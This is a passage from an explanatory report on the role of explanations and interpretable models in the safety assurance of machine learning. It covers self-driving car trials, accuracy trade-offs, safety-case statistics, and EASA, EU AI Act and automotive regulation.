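The researchers also tested the system in a real car, with a safety driver, on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. It still stopped after the team removed the cone, and the display showed that the network was wrongly detecting a stopped vehicle ahead. In another test, the car stopped properly for a cyclist because a separate safety system applied the brakes. The display showed that the network was not taking the cyclist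 into account, and the driver became more careful around the cyclist. Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the explanations helped drivers predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations.

This is promising evidence that using concepts can reduce performance only slightly, even in a demanding system. But the network was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps, so the result doesn't establish how much concepts would affect Motional's best system. An average difference of less than 1% could also hide a larger change in rare situations, which cause many of the serious accidents. Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the car acts only on the displayed concepts. This is true of the last step, from concepts to action, but a concept's name may not match everything that activates it, as with the bone spurs.

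### How much accuracy people would trade

If interpretability does reduce accuracy, someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, put this question to 154 people and discarded ten responses that failed a check. Most participants were students of computer science or business. They saw the estimated accuracy of a readable rule and of a black box for predictions about income, credit or reoffending, and chose which to use.

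About 80% of participants chose the rule over the black box when the rule was up to 4% less accurate. At a loss of 5%, about another 20% switched to the black box, but at least 30% still chose the rule when it was 25% less accurate. These losses are relative, so a 4% loss reduces an accuracy of 95% to 91.2%. The participants had nothing at stake, and none of the questions concerned a patient or a passenger. The finding that participants disagreed widely is probably more reliable than the exact threshold.

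Pan and colleagues conclude that users should be able to choose for each prediction. Their method pairs a black box with a list of rules, ordered so that the most accurate come first. If $t$ is the share of cases that the rules decide and $A(t)$ is the accuracy of the combination, the method looks for a short list that makes

$$\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt$$

as large as possible, so that accuracy stays high however many cases the user leaves to the rules.

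One of their examples predicts juvenile delinquency, and it shows how unevenly the cost of readability can fall.

| Rule | Share of cases | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the rules for everyone would lower accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and none of that loss comes from the first rule. A developer could therefore use the first rule for most cases and the black box for the rest. But the black box would then handle the difficult cases, where a reviewer most needs to understand the output. Developers of safety-critical systems would also be wise to decide in advance which cases go to which model, because a user who can switch between the two may pick whichever gives the answer they expected.

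### Counting the errors that remain

Most of the participants would presumably accept a readable model with 93% accuracy in place of a black box with 95%, since the relative loss in accuracy is only 2.1%. But the readable model makes 40% more errors, 700 in 10,000 cases instead of 500.

The readable model could still be safer if it helped reviewers catch more mistakes. Let $e_B$ and $e_R$ be the numbers of errors made by the black box and the readable model, and let $c_B$ and $c_R$ be the shares that reviewers catch. The readable model leaves fewer errors if

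$$(1 - c_R)\,e_R < (1 - c_B)\,e_B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_R > 1 - \frac{e_B}{e_R}(1 - c_B).$$

If reviewers catch 20% of the black box's errors, 400 remain. For the readable model to end up with fewer, they must catch more than $1 - 400/700$, or about 43%, of its 700 errors. The next table keeps the black box at 95% accuracy and a catch rate of 20%.

| Accuracy of the readable model | Errors in 10,000 cases | Share reviewers must catch to leave 400 |
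|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 20% |
| 94.5% | 550 | 27% |
| 94% | 600 | 33% |
| 93% | 700 | 43% |
| 91% | 900 | 56% |

Raising the catch rate from 20% to 43% would be hard, especially since people who could see the formula in the apartment experiments were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. It also matters which errors the two models share. Suppose the readable model makes the same 500 errors as the black box plus 200 others, and reviewers still catch only 20% of the shared ones. They would have to catch all 200 of the others to leave no more errors uncaught than with the black box.

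Reviewers can also overrule correct outputs. If the readable model led them to reject an extra 1% of its 9,300 correct outputs, that would add 93 errors, and the required catch rate would rise from 43% to 56%.

These counts weight all errors equally, but sending home a patient who needs intensive care is much worse than admitting one who could have stayed at home. If 100 of the black box's errors were missed emergencies, compared with 60 of the readable model's, a hospital could reasonably prefer the readable model despite its 200 extra errors.

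The black box's 500 errors may be an undercount, because the test would score an asthma rule as correct. If that rule led the hospital to withhold needed treatment from 200 patients whose predictions the test had counted as correct, the black box would make 700 harmful or mistaken recommendations, as many as the readable model. A doctor could have found the rule in the readable model's graph and removed it before anyone used the model.

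## What can an explanation prove to a safety assessor or regulator?

An assessor has to judge how a system will behave in cases nobody has seen yet. Developers support that judgment with a safety case, which links a safety claim to evidence through a stated argument. A LIME explanation can be part of the evidence, but its value depends on the claim and on whether the argument allows for the explanation being wrong.

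### Claim, argument and evidence

For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. Developers split this into smaller claims, for example that the camera's detector finds pedestrians reliably and that the brakes respond in time, and attach test results to each. The argument is their explanation of why those results support the claims. A detection rate of 99.9% can be accurate and still be poor evidence of how the detector performs in January if every test photograph was taken in July.

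AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this structure to machine learning. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages: setting the scope, stating safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has a template argument that the developer completes with evidence.

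*A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (Burton, 2022) defines four categories of safety-case evidence and relates them to the causes of unsafe behaviour. Thinking about causes also helps to show what explanations can contribute as evidence. Suppose nearly all the training photographs show pedestrians on pavements, so the detector learns to rely on pavement and later misses someone walking along a motorway. An audit of the data could reveal the gap in the photographs, and a road test could reveal the missed person. An explanation can provide evidence that the detector relies on pavement, but it can't show how often that reliance causes a miss.

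*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper from the French research project DEEL, lists explainability among the main challenges in certifying machine learning. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia, McDermid and colleagues used the results of several explanation methods in a safety argument for their model, which advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. They conclude that such methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

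### Where explanations enter the case

Explanations are most useful for finding hazards. Once developers have confirmed a suspected fault by changing the feature the explanation highlighted and watching the model fail, the safety case can cite that failed test, the repair and the test of the repair instead of the explanation.

Using explanations to show that a model relies on sensible features is much harder, because the claim has to hold for every case the system will meet and each explanation covers only one. An assessor also has to consider whether the method would have revealed a bad feature if the model had used one.

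Explanations can also support the operator. Only a trial with the intended users can establish such a benefit, for instance that doctors reject more wrong outputs when they see an explanation. The experiments so far give little reason to assume it. EASA accepts that users may not need a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and it counts training before the operation as a form of "latent" explainability.

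After an accident, investigators need records of the system's inputs and outputs more than stored explanations. EASA's 2024 guidance calls for enough data to reconstruct the sequence of those inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its user. For airborne systems, the data should be stored in crashworthy memory. With the recorded input and an archived copy of the model, investigators can run LIME later, using any seeds and settings they choose. They do need the original explanation if a pilot saw one, because it may have influenced what the pilot did.

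### Safety cases without explanations

A safety case can be made without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS from start to finish for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. One neural network finds pedestrians in the camera image, and another checks whether the image resembles the training data, so that the system can reject detections in unfamiliar scenes. Neither network explains its outputs. The safety argument relies instead on numerical performance requirements, documented data, test results and narrow operating conditions.

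SMIRK is an easy case in one respect, because its developers generated the images and so knew what each scene contained and could vary it at will. Photographs from real roads contain patterns that nobody chose, and an explanation might help find them. The safety case also covers a research demonstrator, not a car on sale.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an example closer to real use, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and provided its test results. None of this evidence explained an individual output. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. They had deliberately chosen a low-criticality function,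 where the pilot makes the decision, so the agreement is weak evidence of what a regulator would accept for a network that flies the aircraft.

*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that certification should use both "trust by performance" and "trust by understanding", because performance data alone leave failure modes and biases poorly understood. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation, according to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*.

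The asthma rule supports their concern. But adding sensible-looking LIME charts to a model's good scores does little to strengthen a safety case unless someone has measured how often LIME produces sensible-looking charts for a faulty model.

### Three hundred clean explanations

Suppose a developer claims that a pedestrian detector does not rely on the background. To support this claim, the developer draws 300 cases at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, generates an explanation for each, and finds no sign of such reliance.

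Let $p$ be the share of all cases in which the detector does rely on the background, and let $s$ be the chance that the explanation reveals it in such a case. A random case then exposes the fault with probability $sp$, and the chance of 300 clean explanations is $(1 - sp)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/300}}{s} \approx \frac{0.0099}{s}.$$

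| Chance that an explanation reveals the fault | Upper bound on the fault's frequency | Clean explanations needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 300,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

If explanations always reveal the fault when it is present, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than about 1% of cases. If they reveal it only half the time, the bound is about 2%.

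The argument therefore depends on $s$, which the 300 explanations can't supply. To estimate it, the developer could train detectors that rely on the background, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted X-ray signals, and count how often reviewers spot the problem. If they spot it in 20 of 40 cases, the 95% lower bound on $s$ is about 36%, and the bound on the fault's frequency rises to 2.8%. (Because each of the two estimates could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be 90%.)

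Such a trial covers only the kind of fault the developer planted. LIME tends to miss cues that are spread over the whole image or repeated in several patches, so $s$ could be close to zero for those cues.

Random sampling can miss rare conditions too. If snow appears in 0.5% of cases and the detector relies on it every time, the sample of 300 still has a 22% chance of containing no snow. Drawing 300 cases from each important condition, such as snow, fog and darkness, solves this for those conditions.

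A record with no bad explanations can itself be suspicious. If explanations of a detector that works correctly wrongly highlight the background 2% of the time, six of the 300 should look bad on average, and the chance that none does is about 0.2%. An assessor who receives 300 clean explanations should ask how the reviewers defined "reliance", whether they fixed that definition beforehand, and how many explanations they discarded.

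### What testing still has to supply

Safety targets are far stricter than 1%. Under aviation guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The automotive standard ISO 26262 sets a target of under one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. The automotive figure shows the scale of such targets, although reliance on the background isn't a hardware failure.

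The units differ, so a comparison needs an assumption about exposure. Suppose a car in town meets ten pedestrians an hour. A bound of 1% allows the detector to rely on the background in one encounter every ten hours. If the target is one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, other evidence would have to show that at most one in ten million of those encounters leads to a dangerous failure. With the 2% bound, the figure is one in 20 million.

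The problem may be less serious than it sounds, since a detector can use the background and still find the pedestrian. The car also gets many frames in which to detect each person, and a radar may detect people the camera misses. But tests have to establish each of these points, and in particular how often the camera and radar fail together, because heavy rain could affect both.

Developers can also test the claim about backgrounds directly by placing the same pedestrian in front of a different background and checking whether the detector still responds. The 300 explanations take 300,000 model runs at LIME's default for images. The same number of runs would cover 150,000 background swaps, each comparing an original with an altered image. If no swap changed the output, the 95% upper bound would be about 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 100 from the 300 explanations.

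However, the swaps would need 150,000 different scenes, because putting 500 backgrounds behind each of 300 pedestrians would still sample only 300 pedestrians. The bound also covers only backgrounds like those tried, and a pasted figure may have visible edges that affect the detector. A simulator avoids the edges, but its scenes may not resemble real streets.

Road testing alone can't show that the target is met either. Demonstrating fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about 82 years, and any change to the model could mean starting the test again.

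*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers a very large input space. It points to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, proved ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The inputs to those networks are a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. Nobody can write an equally precise property for "there is a pedestrian in this image". EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that, so far, they appear limited to local evaluations.

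### What EASA asks for

The 2024 concept paper is guidance, not law, although EASA can apply it to individual projects. It is the most detailed official treatment of explanations in the fields covered here. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The guidance also excludes systems that keep learning in service.

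EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model meets its requirements and works on new data. Without that confidence, the agency writes, "AI explainability is impractical". A developer therefore can't use appealing explanations to make up for weak data or testing.

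The developer should identify which engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations and document the methods that will provide them. The methods should at least strengthen the link between input and output and help to detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. They may explain the model as a whole or a single output.

EASA lists local approximation, the family to which LIME belongs, among the methods for explaining single outputs, alongside saliency maps and displays of a network's internal activity. It takes these examples from *CoDANN II*, its joint report with the aviation software company Daedalean. EASA calls them illustrative because they mainly concern image networks and the research is still developing. Listing them does not mean that EASA endorses LIME as evidence.

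For users, the requirements depend on how much the system changes their work. An improved display of nearby traffic needs no special explanations, but a tool that recommends a diversion airport does, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow it. The explanation should be clear, arrive at a suitable time and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate.

EASA also says that the developer should "ensure the validity" of each explanation. It suggests how to comply with many of its objectives, but not with this one, and its sections on explainability contain no numerical threshold for fidelity. A developer could report a surrogate's $R^2$, repeat LIME with different seeds or plant known faults, but EASA does not specify which of these is enough.

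The guidance does prescribe several measures that don't depend on explanations. A system should indicate how confident it is in its output and monitor whether its inputs are still within the conditions it was designed for. The developer should also provide a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than in development. Bounds from learning theory are often too loose for large neural networks, so EASA suggests using a large separate test set as an alternative way to obtain them. This applies the same kind of reasoning as the 300 explanations to the model's outputs, where no unknown $s$ weakens the result.

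EASA's position on interpretable models is close to a compromise between Rudin and her critics. It allows developers to choose a simpler model that fits the data less closely, provided that the model meets the performance targets. EASA's reasons are that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better.

EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. The agency told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are key to making sure operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The proposal also covers robustness, monitoring in service and traceable records.

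A second proposal is to connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules. It was not among the latest entries on EASA's consultation list in July 2026. Separately, EASA opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. This issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). The specifications and the third issue are still proposals, so neither yet gives developers a settled standard for explanations.

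### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Three of its articles are relevant to explanations for high-risk systems.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions have to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without supplying LIME or anything like it.

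Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. It also warns against relying too much on the system's output. An explanation that makes people accept more wrong outputs would therefore work against the article's purpose.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single decision. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a tool that prioritises emergency patients. It does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply.

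A LIME chart alone is unlikely to satisfy this article, because it describes the model's output and not the system's role in the decision. If a nurse overruled the model after examining the patient, the chart would omit the main reason for the decision. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU and UK data-protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions that significantly affect them. These rights help people understand and contest decisions, but they do not test whether the system is safe.

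Most of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft and road vehicles only indirectly. The EU has to take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, and EASA began that process for aviation with its 2025 proposal. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices that need assessment by an outside body.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the high-risk requirements apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A developer should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

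### Medical devices and road vehicles

In June 2024 the medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Their principles emphasise information about the whole device, such as its intended use, development and performance, and gaps in its data. They also cover the logic behind an output when it is available. The "Model Facts" sheet for Sepsis Watch is close to what these principles describe. It gave performance figures and warnings but no reasons for a high score.

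In the United States, an explanation can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. A LIME chart seems a weak basis for claiming the exemption, since a doctor can't independently check the weights it shows.

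For cars, the main specification on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024. It builds on existing vehicle safety standards and calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, supported by evidence. Explanation techniques can contribute to that argument, but the specification does not require LIME or any other technique. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to document the system for the approval authority. The car must also record events such as switching the system on or off, but it does not have to explain why it braked.

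The table compares these texts by what they require.

| Text | Explanation of single outputs | Information about the system | Fidelity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Yes, if the user's task needs one | Yes | None |
| EASA proposal, 2025 | Explainability for operators | Yes | None in EASA's public summary |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only where applicable | Yes | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Yes | None |
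| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for a person affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision | None |
| Medical transparency principles, 2024 | The logic, when available | Yes | None |
| Cures Act exemption | The basis for each recommendation | Not the main condition | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not compulsory | Yes, in the assurance argument | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Yes, to the approval authority | None |

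### Setting a threshold where the rules set none

A single minimum fidelity score for all systems would probably do harm, because the fidelity an explanation needs depends on its use, and developers could choose the test inputs that give the best score. But without one, the developer has to propose a minimum and defend it.

EASA's 2024 guidance has separate objectives for surrogate models that replace a slow physics simulation, for example in aircraft design. A surrogate's accuracy should match the credibility of the simulation, or the developer must compensate for the difference. The developer must also document and reduce the uncertainty the surrogate adds. EASA wrote these objectives for surrogates that produce engineering results, not for LIME, but it is reasonable to demand the same of a LIME surrogate when a safety case relies on it to describe a model.

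The other principle concerns AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their work. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 that such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Applied to explanations, this would exempt LIME from qualification when it only suggests faults that engineers then test, but not when 300 clean charts are themselves the evidence.

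To qualify LIME for the claim about backgrounds, the developer would have to measure $s$. The developer could require explanations to reveal at least 90% of planted background faults. If reviewers who don't know which detectors are faulty find the fault in 29 out of 29 randomly chosen cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the requirement is met. After one miss, they would need 45 successes in 46 cases. The developer would have to repeat the trial for each kind of background fault named in the claim, and mix in sound detectors to catch reviewers who report a fault every time.
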